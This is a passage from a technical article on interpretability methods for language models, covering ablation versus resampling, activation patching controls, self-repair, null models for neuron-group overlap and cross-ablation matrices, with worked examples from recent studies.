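$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = w\,(\mu + \varepsilon(x)), \qquad \Delta_{\text{resample}} = w\,(\varepsilon(x) - \varepsilon(x''))$$

where $x''$ is the other input. Resampling cancels the constant part, and the constant part is nearly all of this neuron's activation.

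A second hypothetical neuron, unlike the first, carries content. In a two-option quiz, its activation is 2.5 when the correct option is A and 0 when it is B, and it again has an effect of 0.4 per unit on the margin of A over B. The table gives the change in that margin on a question whose answer is A, when half of all answers are A.

| Intervention | Constant neuron | Neuron for the letter |
|---|---|---|
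| Zero ablation | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Mean ablation over the quiz | close to 0 | −0.5 |
| Resampling from a question with answer A | about ±0.05 | 0 |
| Resampling from a question with answer B | about ±0.05 | −1.0 |
| Doubling the activation | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Zero ablation and amplification cannot distinguish these neurons. Resampling can, but only if the replacement activation comes from a question with a different answer. If the quiz has two possible answers and the other question is chosen at random, the second neuron's activation will stay the same half the time, so the average effect understates its role.

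### Twelve neurons for capital questions

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found what looks like a whole group of constant neurons. In the first of the preprint's two studies, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, answers ten questions about capital cities. Each question follows three solved examples and offers two options labelled A and B, such as Paris and Stockholm. The margin compares the correct letter with the other one.

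Yavuz took candidates from layers 14 and 21 and changed activations only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. He estimated each neuron's effect as activation times gradient, then measured the effect of zeroing each neuron individually. The group consists of the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. Twelve neurons have only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so he could measure all of them.

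Zeroing the twelve neurons lowered the margin by 27 per cent (95 per cent interval 26 to 30). Zeroing twelve random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no measurable effect. The contributions were almost perfectly additive. The sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the effect of any subset with an $R^2$ of 0.99 and a slope of 1.00, and no pair of neurons interacted beyond the threshold Yavuz had set. The group also seemed to generalise. When he reworded the questions, the ranking of the subsets by effect hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00). On ten new questions, zeroing the same twelve neurons lowered the margin by 24 per cent, compared with about zero for random neurons. One neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect on all ten original questions, even when he swapped the order of the options, and on all ten new ones.

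When Yavuz replaced the twelve activations with those from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1 per cent or less, even though the results above would usually count as good evidence for a reused group. It made no difference whether the other question had the same correct letter, and replacing the activations with their average over other capital questions had no effect either. This is because the activations barely vary. Their median size was 2.53, and a neuron's median distance from its own average on the other questions was 0.12.

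The size of the resampling effect fits this explanation. The activations differ from their averages by about 5 per cent of their size, so if the margin responds roughly in proportion, resampling should remove about 5 per cent of what zeroing removes, or a little over 1 per cent of the margin. The nearly constant activations also explain why the effect transfers to new questions. If a neuron's activation is near 2.5 on every question, zeroing it subtracts nearly the same vector from the residual stream each time, so we would expect similar effects on questions about France and Sweden even if the neurons carried no information about either country.

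The study is a small, single-author preprint on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it uses ten questions to choose the group and ten to test it. Yavuz drew only one random group per question. He also chose the neurons by the effect of zeroing them, which favours large activations whether or not they vary. The result therefore does not show that most published groups are of this kind. In his second study, on questions that take two reasoning steps, activations from other questions did disrupt the answers. The first study also does not show what the constant signal is for. All its questions concern capitals, so the group could support the choice between two letters on any subject.

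### Random and content-matched controls

A random control applies the same intervention to randomly drawn neurons, to check whether any disturbance of that size would change the output. Eswar and colleagues saw this happen with their larger deletions. A group of a dozen neurons out of thousands can easily have a larger effect than the control, because most neurons are nearly inactive on a given token and zeroing them changes little. The comparison is also biased if the researcher tests the group on the inputs used to choose it, since the group then has a large effect on them by construction.

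A random control is more demanding when its neurons come from the same layers as the group being tested, and it helps to match them by activation as well. Yavuz partly controlled for activation by adding a comparison with highly active neurons that had a low estimated effect. Drawing many random groups also helps show how unusual the result is. If a group chosen on other data has a larger effect than all of 99 random groups, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100. A single draw doesn't allow this calculation, but Yavuz's random effects were so close to zero that more draws would probably not have changed the conclusion.

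Even a perfect random control can't distinguish the constant neuron from the neuron for the letter, since both outperform random neurons by the same amount. Telling them apart requires a content-matched control, which takes the group's activations from inputs with the same form but different content. For a question about the capital of France, the activations could come from a question about the capital of Japan in the same format. If the model's answer stays the same, the group carries little that distinguishes the two questions. If the answer gets worse, the group carries something specific to the input, but this might be the country, the position of the correct option or the length of the name.

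Heimersheim and Nanda show how to narrow this down with the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". If the source sentence has different names in the same places, patching finds components that represent the names. If it has the same two names in the opposite order, with John still giving the milk, patching finds components that represent the position of the recipient's name. A source in which the concept has the same value but other details differ is a useful control, because patching a group that represents only the concept should then leave the answer unchanged. If this replacement also lowers the margin, part of the measured effect comes from disruption.

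*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, similarly recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts, and controls that patch unrelated activations. No single intervention rules out every alternative explanation. For example, the twelve capital neurons passed a random control and a test on new questions, and failed only when their values came from a different question.

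### How the method changes the conclusion

The conflict between zeroing and resampling is one case of a more general problem. Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated earlier patching experiments with different methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (ICLR 2024). These experiments start from a corrupted prompt, on which the model fails, and restore activations from the intact one. To corrupt "The Eiffel Tower is in", researchers can either add random noise to the vectors that represent "Eiffel Tower" or replace the landmark with a similar one, such as the Colosseum.

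On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the researchers restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which an earlier study had taken as evidence that the middle layers store facts. With replacement prompts there was hardly any peak, and the maximum effect was two to five times lower. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement prompts gave the sharper peak.

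Zhang and Nanda also looked for the attention heads that help GPT-2 small complete "John gave a book to" with the right name. Across 500 prompts, noise and replacement prompts picked out different heads. One head that earlier work had found helpful appeared harmful under noise. This head normally detects that a name has occurred before, but on noisy inputs it mostly stopped attending to the first occurrence. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, which breaks the mechanisms under study. They therefore recommend replacement prompts. They also recommend measuring the logit margin, because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. If the corrupted prompt has already brought the answer's probability close to zero, it can hardly fall further.

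These experiments concern whole layers and attention heads, but the same reasoning applies to neuron groups. A claim about a group is supported only for the kind of replacement used to test it.

### States the model never visits

If a neuron is near 2.5 on every input of a task, zeroing it gives it a value that it never takes there. Replacing its activation with an average can be just as unnatural. A neuron that is at 0 on half the inputs and at 2.5 on the other half has an average of 1.25, which no input produces. Intervening on a group can also create combinations of activations that no input produces. In the three-neuron example from the discussion of co-activation, neuron 2 is active for plural nouns and neuron 3 for singular ones, so exactly one of them is always on. Zeroing both turns both off, and resampling each neuron from a different sentence could turn both on. Taking all the group's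 activations from one source sentence avoids this, although they may still conflict with the unchanged neurons.

Models have not learned to handle such states, and their responses can mislead researchers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, traced one such response to the normalisation step just before the logits. This step divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the length of the vector. If an ablation shortens the vector, the factor falls to $S'$ and all the remaining contributions to the logits grow. For a component whose direct contribution to the correct token's logit changes by $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$, the logit changes by

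$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the component contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the component makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$. This drop is only about three fifths of the component's contribution, even though no later neuron or attention head has responded to the removal.

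Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for an attention head in Pythia-160m, on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer. The ratio was above 1 on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 99 per cent under mean ablation and on 91 per cent under resampling. For another head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been increasing that logit. They advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the normalisation factor fixed.

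### Self-repair

Later layers can also react to an ablation and restore part of what it removed, which is known as self-repair. Researchers measure it by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the amount the component's own output adds to the answer's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when researchers replace the component's output and let the rest of the model respond. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has restored 0.3.

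McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in the Google DeepMind preprint *The Hydra Effect*, ablated layers in a 7-billion-parameter version of the company's Chinchilla model. On 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

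A second form of repair comes from late MLP layers. In the intact model, these layers often push down the logit of the most likely token, cancelling part of what the attention layers contributed. When an ablation reduces that contribution, the MLPs push the logit down less. In the middle layers, the two forms of repair together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain how it learned to cope with missing parts.

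Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single attention heads too, in models from several families and on ordinary text instead of a narrow set of prompts. In their main experiment they ablated each head of Pythia-1b on a million tokens. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. By their rough estimate, the normalisation factor accounts for about 30 per cent of the repaired effect. A few neurons in the last MLP layer often provided much of the rest. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. These neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160m, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 per cent of the tokens where repair was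 largest.

When models self-repair, a large drop in the margin is still evidence that the group matters, but a small drop may mean either that the model does not use the group or that later layers have compensated for its absence. Repeating the ablation with all later activations held at their original values can help distinguish the two. If the drop is then much larger, compensation probably explains the original small drop. Neither study ablated small groups of MLP neurons, so it is still unclear how strongly models compensate for the loss of twenty or a hundred neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda expect ablation to still reveal important components, since even 30 per cent of a large effect is usually easy to detect.

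### Dose

Amplifying a group raises the same difficulty, because later layers may counteract the stronger signal. The preprint *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed the contribution of the one before it. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers scaled one layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size, and found that the next layer's reversal grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often added to the residual stream in the direction of the missing contribution, which resembles self-repair.

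The next layer's correction cancelled almost all of the contribution along some directions and increased it by about half along others. Doubling a group's activations might therefore have almost no effect or an enlarged one, depending on the direction in which its neurons write. The correction weakened once the researchers amplified a layer beyond twice its normal output, and they suggest this as a reason why steering sometimes requires activations up to ten times the highest natural value. But they scaled whole layers, and did not test individual neurons or whether steering works by overcoming the correction.

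The effect of a given dose also differs between neurons. In the preprint *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of neurons that make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Their neurons are coordinates of attention head outputs, not MLP neurons. For each neuron $j$, they computed the average difference $a'_j$ between its activation on prompts with ten examples and on prompts with none. The intervention adds $s_j a'_j$ to the activation, with a separate strength $s_j$ for each neuron.

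One experiment in Llama 3.2 3B used a gradient to pick the 16 neurons predicted to help most with English-to-French translation, then varied the strength of the intervention on some of them. Some neurons with a large predicted benefit lowered the logit of the correct word. For others, the logit did not rise linearly with strength. When two neurons in different layers were changed at once, their best strengths differed. So the near-perfect additivity in Yavuz's capital questions does not hold for neuron groups in general.

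To deal with this, the method starts from the neurons selected by gradient, then repeatedly revises both the set and the strength of each neuron. Ernst and colleagues tested it on 12 tasks with Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. With 64 neurons, average accuracy on each of the two groups of tasks ranged from 86 to 98 per cent across the three models. It ranged from 53 to 74 per cent without the revision step and with one strength for all 64 neurons, and from 1 to 28 per cent without any intervention. The comparison changes the neurons and their strengths together, so it does not separate their contributions, but it does show that scaling every neuron in a group by the same constant, the usual form of amplification, can make the group look weaker than it is.

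These experiments show that setting the neurons' activations can produce a behaviour, but not that the model relies on those neurons when it learns the task from examples. In a further experiment, Ernst and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B towards 150 text concepts, using 256 neurons for each. Related concepts tended to share more neurons, but 81 neurons appeared in over 80 per cent of the sets. Two concepts' groups can therefore overlap simply because some neurons help to steer the model towards almost any concept.

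## Telling reuse from coincidence

Two inputs can recruit the same neurons without sharing a concept. One reason is that some neurons, like those in Ernst and colleagues' steering sets, help with almost any concept. To call an overlap reuse, a researcher has to rule out the other things the inputs share, mostly by finding inputs that share one of them at a time.

### Rival explanations

Suppose "The capital of Jordan is" and "The official language of Jordan is" activate many of the same neurons. These neurons may represent the country, but some neurons respond to a word whatever it means. Since both prompts contain the word "Jordan", the shared neurons might be just as active on "Michael Jordan".

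Busy neurons, which are active or have high attribution on most inputs, are another possible cause of overlap. They appear in nearly every list of top neurons, so any two lists will share some of them.

The same neurons can also matter for two prompts simply because the prompts share an answer. "The capital of France is" and "The Louvre is in the city of" both lead to "Paris", so late-layer neurons that raise the logit of "Paris" will matter for both, even if the model reaches the answer in different ways. Arora and colleagues' "say Austin" neurons may work this way.

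The same goes for task format. A group that helps a model choose between options labelled A and B will turn up for multiple-choice questions on any subject, and Yavuz's twelve neurons might be such a group. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, because one group can contain neurons of several kinds.

### How much overlap comes from the word

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, an April preprint, measured the effect of shared words directly. They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distant senses, such as "bank", from a corpus in which annotators had marked the sense of each word. They then compared the neuron activations at that word for four kinds of sentence pair:

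| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender, twice | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different word | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

With $M$ for the average similarity of the activations, their lexical contribution ratio is

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{word only}} - M_{\text{meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

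If a shared word adds $w$ to the similarity, a shared meaning adds $m$, and the two effects add up, the ratio equals $(w-m)/(w+m)$. It is 0 if word and meaning contribute equally and 1 if only the word contributes.

The ratio was positive at every layer of all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. This means a shared word added about 6.5 times as much similarity as a shared meaning in the first layer, and 1.8 times as much in the last. In Llama 2 70B, sentences that shared only the word had an average cosine similarity of 0.117, compared with 0.076 for sentences that shared only the meaning.

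These ratios probably overstate the problem for neuron groups in general. Ait Hou and Hwa measured activations at the word itself, where the signal of its identity should be strongest, rather than at later tokens, where the model produces an answer. GPT-2's input vectors already give a ratio of 0.71 before any processing. Synonyms also seldom mean exactly the same thing, whereas a repeated word is identical. Still, two prompts that share a word will share neurons for that reason alone.

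They also tested whether the difference matters causally. For 53 words in GPT-2, they chose 142 neurons that strongly favoured one of the word's two senses, 142 that strongly favoured the other, 142 that were about equally active on both ("sense-blind") and 142 at random. They mean-ablated each set at the word's position and measured the change in perplexity.

| Neurons removed | Change on sense A sentences | Change on sense B sentences |
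|---|---|---|
| Sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the sense B neurons damaged sense B far more than sense A. The evidence for the sense A neurons is much weaker, since random neurons changed perplexity by a similar amount in the opposite direction. The sense-blind neurons had little effect on either sense. If a researcher compared the neurons active on "bank" in two contexts, many of the shared ones would be sense-blind.

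### One group, three sets of inputs

The usual way to separate the explanations is to choose a group on one set of inputs and test it on others that differ in controlled ways. In the following design, the inputs in set A have the concept and one particular wording. Those in set B share the concept but not the wording, and those in set C share the wording but not the concept. If the concept is the country that a prompt is about, the inputs could be:

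| Set | Input | Expected answer | What it shares with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The capital of Jordan is | Amman | |
| B | In the country where Petra lies, people pay in | dinars | the country |
| C, same word | Michael Jordan was a star of professional | basketball | the word "Jordan" |
| C, same format | The capital of Texas is | Austin | the form of the question |

The test has five steps.

1. Write A inputs for many countries and choose the group on some of them, including its size, layers and token positions.
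2. Freeze the group and check on the remaining A inputs that it has an effect.
3. Write the B and C inputs, and keep only those that the unmodified model answers correctly.
4. Apply the same intervention to the group on B and C. Repeat it with random neurons that match the group by layer and by how often they are active.
5. Compare the pattern of effects with the predictions of each explanation.

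Freezing matters because a researcher has many choices. If someone tries 20 group sizes on B and each has a 5 per cent chance of transferring by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent, assuming independent trials. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), a study of symbolic operations, separates the data for building the intervention from the data for confirming it. Its design also fixes the correction for multiple tests in advance and includes controls that use the wrong operation or no operation.

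The explanations predict different results. The table's last column covers patching, in which the researcher replaces the group's activations on the Petra prompt with those from "The capital of Japan is".

| What the neurons respond to | Ablation on B | Ablation on "Michael Jordan" | Ablation on "The capital of Texas" | Petra prompt, patched from Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country | worse | unchanged | unchanged | yen |
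| The word "Jordan" | unchanged | worse | unchanged | dinars |
| Most inputs (busy neurons) | worse | worse | worse | no consistent answer |
| The answer token | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | dinars, or a shift towards Tokyo |
| The question format | unchanged | unchanged | worse | dinars |

Some activity on C is compatible with reuse, because early neurons that respond to "Jordan" as a country may also be active on "Michael Jordan", before the model has combined the two names. The group's effect on the answer is more informative, but only if the answer depends on the shared word. It does for "Michael Jordan was a star of professional", since "Michael was a star of professional" leaves the sport open. If a C input had the same answer without "Jordan", the group would pass the test even if it only detected the word.

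### Patching across forms

A group can fail to transfer under ablation because of self-repair, or appear to transfer because ablation disrupts the model. Patching across forms is a stricter test. The researcher takes the group's activations from an A input with a different concept value, here Japan, and writes them into a B input, here the Petra prompt. The patch succeeds if the model answers "yen", which is the correct B answer for Japan and occurs in neither original run. If the model answers "Tokyo" instead, the group carries the answer to the A prompt, not the country. If it still answers "dinars", either the group does not carry the country or later layers do not read it from these neurons on this kind of prompt.

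As a control, patching from "The capital of Jordan is" should leave "dinars" unchanged. Patching from B into A is also worthwhile, since a group might carry the country in both forms but influence the answer in only one.

The researcher also has to choose the token at which to write the activations, because the country may become available at different tokens in the two prompts. For this reason, *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), which patches concepts between translation prompts, lets the source and target positions differ. It takes the activations from the last token, where the model was expected to represent the concept. A patch at the wrong position can fail even if the model reuses the group.

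A success rate for patching between forms is easier to interpret alongside the rate for patching within a single form. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes this comparison for inputs from different frequency bands. In models with at least 160 million parameters, patching between bands made the output follow the source at least 94 per cent of the time, and patching within a band did at most 0.4 percentage points better. The experiment replaced the whole residual stream at the position where the model predicts the next token, not selected neurons. That vector may already contain the answer, so the result does not show which neurons the bands share.

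Patching between formats can look better than it should when the two problems share an answer. Naganna and colleagues (*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test*) copied activations from an arithmetic problem the model had solved into a problem in another format that it had got wrong. Some donor problems had the same operator and numbers as the target, and therefore the same answer. If patching worked only with these donors, that could mean the neurons carry the answer. They also used donors with the same operator but different numbers, and patched random neurons.

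Output format can also determine whether a patch works. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studies in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in the prompt. Transplanting activations between prompts for the same operation never worked when the output formats differed, but worked 90 per cent of the time when the formats had a similar structure. The paper concludes that the model represents a template for the output rather than the abstract task. Patching only between similarly formatted prompts would have made the activations look like a representation of the task.

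### Cross-ablation and double dissociation

The same idea extends to many tasks at once. In a cross-ablation matrix, the entry $D_{ij}$ is the loss of accuracy on task $j$ after the researcher removes the group $S_i$ chosen on task $i$:

$$D_{ij} = \mathrm{acc}_j(\text{intact}) - \mathrm{acc}_j(S_i \text{ removed})$$

The invented matrix below gives these losses in percentage points.

| Group chosen on | Country capitals | Country currencies | State capitals | Addition |
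|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country capitals | 40 | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| Country currencies | 25 | 38 | 2 | 3 |
| State capitals | 5 | 2 | 35 | 2 |
| Addition | 2 | 3 | 1 | 45 |

Damaging the neuron group for either country capitals or currencies also impairs the other task, which suggests that the two groups share neurons for countries. If they shared only neurons for the question format, the strongest effects would be between country capitals and state capitals instead. A group that impairs many tasks when damaged would probably contain widely used neurons, while a task impaired by damage to almost any group would probably just be easy to disrupt.

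Suppose removing the currency group lowers scores by 38 points on currency questions and 3 points on addition. This could happen just because currency questions are easier to disrupt, so the effect has to hold in the other direction too. If removing the addition group lowers scores by 45 points on addition and only 3 on currency questions, a difference in fragility can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. They use it to infer from patients with different brain injuries that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

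Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, a preprint from August, built a matrix of this kind for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest attribution at the last token of the prompt, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Then, for each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks, they ran the model on the second task and replaced the activations of the first task's neurons with those from a version of the second task's input that has a different answer.

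Groups from the same domain lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on average, and groups from other domains lowered it by 2.5. In Qwen2.5-32B, language groups lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on other language tasks and by 0.4 on tasks from other domains, and groups from those domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by 0.4. This is a clear double dissociation between language and the other domains. Social reasoning was less clearly separated. In the same model, social groups lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 5.6 points and groups from other domains lowered it by 3.3, a difference that was not statistically significant.

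Han and colleagues also considered whether similar prompts might explain the result. They grouped the tasks by neuron overlap and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, compared with 0.39 for the best measure of similarity between the prompts' texts. When they ran the same procedure on GPT-2, which fails most of the reasoning tasks, the three kinds of reasoning did not separate.

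Their controls are less conclusive about task format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, two solved examples followed by a new case. Measures of text similarity may only partly capture this similarity, and GPT-2 may fail to process the format for the same reason that it fails the task. Tasks in one domain also don't necessarily share a concept. The matrix shows that the neurons have effects across related tasks, but finding out what they carry would require patching across forms.

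The size of the units strongly affects the matrix. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a May preprint, tested five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and two sets of science questions. They summarised each task by a specificity gap:

$$\text{gap}_j = D_{jj} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \ne j} D_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, and a gap of zero means a task's own group does no more damage than other tasks' groups. With integrated gradients, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points for whole attention heads and MLPs, and 29.4 points for neurons. With RelP, the gaps were 5.4 and 26.8 points. The groups of heads and MLPs overlapped heavily even between unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani therefore question earlier studies that took shared attention heads as evidence of a shared algorithm.

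Neurons were more specific, but they rarely recurred within a task. Li and Subramani selected the top 10 per cent of neurons for each of 1,000 examples. Only about 4 per cent of a typical example's selected neurons appeared in at least half of the examples. Removing these recurring neurons still did more damage than removing the same number of random neurons. Only the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark, had neuron groups that overlapped noticeably. Both are multiple-choice, but that format doesn't seem to be enough to produce the overlap, because the neurons for a third multiple-choice task did not overlap with theirs.

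Other work on several tasks, including *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), also separates general neurons from the rest. That paper studies models that process images and text. It selects the top 1 per cent of neurons for each of four tasks, sorts them by the exact combination of tasks they matter for, and ablates the resulting 15 sets. Ablating the neurons common to all four tasks shows how much of any cross-task damage comes from general neurons, without relying on an activity threshold to identify them.

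### How much overlap to expect by chance

Cross-ablation takes many runs, so researchers often begin by counting how many neurons the lists for two concepts share. Whether the count is surprising depends on the null model, the assumption about how the lists would look if the concepts were unrelated.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model has 100,000 neurons, and a researcher selects 500 for one input and 500 for another. The two lists have 83 neurons in common. If each list were a random draw from all the neurons, each of the 500 neurons in the first list would have a 500 in 100,000 chance of being in the second:

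$$500 \times \frac{500}{100{,}000} = 2.5$$

An overlap of 83 is more than thirty times this. But suppose the model has 2,000 busy neurons, and any list of top neurons comes entirely from these. Then the expected overlap is

$$500 \times \frac{500}{2{,}000} = 125$$

With random draws from the busy pool, the overlap would typically vary by about 8 around this value. An overlap of 83 is well below what busy neurons alone could produce, so it is no evidence for a shared concept. Even if only about 407 of the neurons in each list came from the busy pool and the others from elsewhere, the expected overlap would be 83.

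Both calculations are special cases of one formula. Let $\pi_j$ be the probability that neuron $j$ appears in a list for an unrelated concept. For two independent lists,

$$\mathbb{E}\,|S_1 \cap S_2| = \sum_j \pi_j^2$$

If neuron $j$ appears in each of two independent lists with probability $\pi_j$, the lists share $\sum_j \pi_j^2$ neurons on average. This is 2.5 for 100,000 neurons with a probability of 0.005 each, and 125 for 2,000 neurons with a probability of 0.25 each. A researcher can estimate each $\pi_j$ by using the same scoring method to make lists for many unrelated concepts and counting how often each neuron appears. By this formula, the 81 neurons that recurred in more than 80 per cent of Ernst and colleagues' sets would alone give an average pair of sets at least $81 \times 0.8^2 \approx 52$ shared neurons out of 256.

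Many studies use only the simpler null. *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (2026), for example, compares the neurons that matter for different kinds of brain recording in models that turn them into speech. It measures overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in either set, and compares it with the overlap between two random sets of the same size, drawn 1,000 times for each layer. The overlap was five to eight times that of the random sets in a recurrent layer, but no higher than chance in a convolutional layer. The random draws correct for layer size, but they treat all neurons in a layer alike, so they do not rule out busy neurons as the cause of the overlap in the recurrent layer.

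The simple null, which assumes random lists of neurons, can be misleading. Two random lists that each contain 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.05 per cent. In Han and colleagues' data, the average index was 12.9 per cent for tasks from the same domain, but it was still 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains, about sixty times the random value. Judged by the simple null, addition and inferring someone's emotions would look closely related. Han and colleagues instead tested the difference in overlap between same-domain and different-domain tasks by shuffling the domain labels 10,000 times.

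An estimate based on unrelated concepts can also be too strict. If a group represents something that most texts contain, such as the past tense, its neurons will appear in many lists. Overlap counts can't distinguish them from general-purpose neurons, so the researcher needs patching to find out whether their activations vary with the tense.

### Calibrating overlap in a code model

An overlap also needs an upper reference point, because even two lists for the same concept differ if the prompts differ. In the single-author preprint *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measures both the lower and upper reference points for Python constructs, such as the "for" loop, in OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model with 147,456 neurons.

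For each construct, Wilam generated 720 prompts that use it and 720 that contain the same word in another role. For the "for" loop, the second set has "for" inside comments, strings and names, and sometimes in a comprehension, a compact expression that builds a list. Each neuron's score is the difference between its average activations on the two sets, divided by its normal variation at similar positions in ordinary code. The subtraction removes the response to the word itself. The 7,373 neurons with the highest scores, 5 per cent of the total, form the construct's group. Wilam then repeated the procedure with new names and surrounding code. The overlap between the two groups is the ceiling.

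| Groups compared | Share of neurons in common |
|---|---|
| Two random groups | 0.05 |
| "for" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension | about 0.25 |
| Indented and unindented "for" loops | 0.49 |
| "for" loops, with two sets of prompts | 0.87 |

The model's tokeniser turns an indented "for" and one at the start of a line into different tokens, whose input vectors are nearly unrelated. The loops still shared about half their neurons, twice as many as two different uses of the word did. This seems to contradict Ait Hou and Hwa, who found that a shared word matters more than a shared meaning. But Wilam's score subtracts the response to the word before ranking the neurons, so it should favour roles over words by construction.

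The lower reference point of 0.05 assumes that all neurons are equally likely to be in a group, but Wilam's data show that they are not. Neurons that belong to many constructs' groups were up to five times as likely as the average neuron to be in the "for" group. If every group were drawn from a pool of neurons with this higher rate, unrelated groups would share 0.25 of their neurons, as much as the two uses of "for" do. The real figure is probably lower, because membership falls off gradually across neurons. The highest overlaps Wilam reports between statements and built-in names were 0.20, for "del" and "delattr", and 0.09, for "global" and "globals". Even these pairs, which do related jobs, overlap by less than 0.25, which suggests that neurons common to many groups usually produce much less overlap than that on their own. However, statements may share neurons with each other that names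 don't use.

Wilam also examined what constructs that share many neurons have in common. Clustering 14,196 pairs by overlap recovered the split between grammatical elements and built-in names. Within the names, it separated exceptions, warnings, functions and types. The only grammatical family it recovered was the four comprehensions. It did not separate statements from expressions, or group the statements that assign a value to a name. The shared neurons therefore reflect the kind of thing a name refers to more than its place in Python's grammar. Context may explain part of this, since exception names often come after "raise" or "except", and a neuron that responds to those words would appear in many exception groups.

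An ablation test supports the claim that the groups affect the model's predictions. For 16 constructs whose grammar fixes the next token, zeroing the group raised the model's prediction loss at that token by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random groups of the same size. The increase was larger than the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs, but it exceeded the increase from all 320 random groups for only 8. Wilam zeroed each construct's group only on that construct's prompts, so the experiment does not test whether neurons shared by two constructs have the same function in both.

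## Redundant and interchangeable neurons within a group

The tests for reuse take the group as given, although which neurons it includes depends on a cut-off the researcher chooses. Wilam, for example, kept the top 5 per cent of the model's neurons, and Yavuz kept twelve. Some of the neurons on such a list may be able to produce the full effect without the others, and another subset of the list may do so just as well. The list would then be one of several sets of neurons that could equally be called the group.

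### Minimal sets and interactions

Counting alternative sets of neurons requires a criterion for success, such as "the model still answers correctly when only these neurons are intact" or "patching these neurons flips the answer". A set is minimal if it meets the criterion but no smaller subset of it does. Two minimal sets are disjoint alternatives if they share no neurons.

Suppose four equal neurons, A, B, C and D, signal that a subject is plural. The margin of "are" over "is" is 3 if at least two of them are active, and 0 otherwise. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the six pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Some of these pairs, such as AB and CD, share no neurons. Removing any one or two neurons leaves the margin at 3. Someone who ablates neurons singly or in pairs will conclude that none of the four matters, and a ranking by single-neuron effects will leave them all out of the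 group.

The number of minimal sets depends on the criterion. If the criterion is that removing the set breaks the behaviour, the minimal sets are the four possible trios of neurons. Any two trios overlap, so no two of them are disjoint alternatives.

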